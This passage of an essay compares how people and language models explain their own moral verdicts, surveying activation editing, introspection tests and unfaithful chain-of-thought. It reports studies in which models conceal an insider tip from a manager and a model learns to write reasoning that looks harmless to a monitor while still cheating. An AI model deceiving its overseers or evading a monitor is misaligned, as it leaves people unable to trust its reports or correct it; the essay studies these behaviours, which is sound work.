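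Editing a model's written reasons to see whether its verdict changes can mislead in both directions. The verdict may change only because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write. If the verdict stays the same, the reason may still have mattered, because models can often reach the same answer by another route when one is blocked. Even so, if a model's verdict reliably changes when one of its written reasons is edited, there is better evidence that the reason explains the verdict than there is for almost any justification a person gives.

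### Changing an activation and asking again

Researchers can also edit a model's activations. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Part of the model's activity seemed to represent Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that part and put in the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

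In a model, researchers could replace whatever represents "he meant to flatter the host" with whatever represents "he meant to be kind" and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. Psychologists can't do anything like this with people. They can compare patients who have brain damage with other people, or give half their participants propranolol, but they can't return Nora to the moment before she judged Tom, alter one state and have her judge him again. Activations could therefore pass the consequences test far more convincingly than any implicit measure of people has.

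The method has difficulties. Lindsey and colleagues found the Texas component using a substitute model that was trained to imitate the original and is easier to interpret, and analysing each prompt took a lot of human work. Moral states may also be harder to isolate than the Texas component. When Wu and Shi pushed Gemma towards seeing a wish to harm in Dr Bauer, its ratings of self-interest and concern for others also rose.

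A successful edit also doesn't settle what kind of state it changed. Šekrst and Geld discuss a game in which researchers altered a model's activations so that a description of them would read "even numbers are penalized" instead of "rewarded". The model's choices changed, which the researchers took as evidence that they had found its belief about the game. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit may instead have worked like a new line in the instructions. Similarly, an edit that makes a model condemn Tom might change its evaluation of him, or only its information about what he did.

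### What justifications are for

People often give reasons to protect their reputation or their opinion of themselves. Haidt compares them to lawyers, and the bystanders who denied that others had influenced them had an obvious motive. A chatbot doesn't normally have a reputation to protect from one conversation to the next. Its justifications come from training on human writing and then on feedback that rewards answers people like. The model need not be protecting anything, even when the results look the same, as when Gemma credited Dr Bauer with more concern for others than its activations seemed to represent.

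Shkolnikov's other experiments suggest that models can behave like a person hiding something without having the same motive. The models played an automated trader that had traded on an insider tip and had to tell a manager whether it had received secret information. They leaned more towards concealing the tip when the manager didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points for one model and 13 for the other. That looks like a person hiding something, but the effect almost vanished when Shkolnikov phrased the question negatively.

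Telling the models that Alpha's objective was to maximize returns also made them lean towards concealment. This tendency rose by 12 points in one model and 9 in the other when concealment protected the gains. It still rose by 3 to 4 points when concealment meant losing the gains, even though a trader lying for profit would have had reason to tell the truth. The models may have associated profit-driven traders with secrecy, whether or not secrecy was profitable. This result is tentative, because Shkolnikov's checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell short.

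Training can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Bowen Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for written reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning but kept cheating.

We should be most suspicious of people's words when they have something to protect, but of a model's answers on topics where training has rewarded making a good impression, which surely include morality. This is the strongest reason to examine a model's activations as well as its answers, though it holds only as long as developers don't also train the model to produce reassuring activations.

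### Can a model know itself better than a stranger does?

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers carries over to models almost unchanged, because it makes no assumptions about feelings or brains.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) come close to this, though with drugs, policies and software instead of moral cases. In one task, models chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients stick to it. The researchers estimated from thousands of choices how much each attribute counted, and these estimates predicted 80 per cent of new choices. When the models named the attribute that had mattered most, their answers matched the estimates only 61 per cent of the time, ranging from 37 per cent for one small model choosing software to 85 per cent for another choosing policies.

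In a new conversation, Freedman and Toni also had the same model rate how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. These ratings also matched the estimates 61 per cent of the time, so having made the choice gave a model no overall advantage in explaining it. A different model would be a better outside observer, because the same model has the same preferences in a new conversation. Felix Binder and colleagues made that comparison in 2024 and found that, after extra training for the task, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had learned from the first one's answers.

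Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this kind of advantage isn't enough to show introspection, because a model might predict its behaviour by running through the same processing again, without representing anything about its own states. They also found that some apparent successes didn't involve any inside knowledge. In one of these, Li Ji-An and colleagues trained a probe to detect wrongdoing in sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and sorted the sentences by the probe's reading of the model's activations. After seeing some examples, the model could tell which group a new sentence belonged to, which seemed to show that it was monitoring its own activations.

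But the groups largely matched right and wrong, so the model could have named the group by judging the sentences, as any reader could. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, which produced a direction in the activations with no moral meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would have got by always naming the larger group.

Other experiments test whether models notice changes to their activations. Lindsey added a direction for a concept, such as "bread", to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open models. Neither model reported an injected thought when there was none. Qwen3-235B detected injected thoughts up to 54 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 405B up to 32 per cent, depending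 on where in the network the researchers had added them. Neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can introspect, but detect only that something is unusual and then make up what it is. The researchers compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Nora would be in a similar position if she knew that Tom's remark bothered her but had to guess why.

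Singh and colleagues are more sceptical. In one condition, they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had detected real injections well often reported an injected thought in this condition too. They couldn't distinguish the two situations even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer. Some of Lederman and Mahowald's own controls also support scepticism. At a setting where Qwen detected injections well, it claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands.

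The two papers agree on most of the facts but disagree over whether a model's sense that something is odd should be called introspection. The choice of term matters little for moral verdicts, because a model that can't identify which concept researchers have just added to its activations is unlikely to report reliably which consideration produced its verdict on Tom.

### Fluent reasons

We shouldn't trust an explanation more because it is fluent, whether it comes from a person or a model. In a follow-up to the first choice blindness experiment, which Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers compared how people explained the choices they had made with how they explained the swapped ones, and found few systematic differences. Barez and colleagues give an example from a model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its activations showed that it partly relied on stored patterns for adding numbers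 of roughly those sizes. When asked how it had done the sum, it gave the usual explanation of adding the digits and carrying the one, just as the man gave the usual explanation for enjoying the party.

One might reply that this holds models to a higher standard than people, who rationalize all the time. Barez and colleagues answer that we can often check people's reasons against documents and other evidence, and that we may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. Researchers often skip the check. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, about a fifth relied on the written reasoning as a true account of how the model reached its answer. (A language model did the sorting, and a partial check by hand suggested that it counted somewhat too many.)

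If asked why Tom did nothing wrong, a model would probably say that the truth would have hurt the host for no purpose. People often give this reason for white lies, so the model could produce it whether or not it had affected the verdict. Nora gave the same reason, and we can test both her and the model by changing the story so that the host is cooking the same dish for a wedding next week and has begged Tom to be frank. If the verdict doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on sparing the host's feelings.
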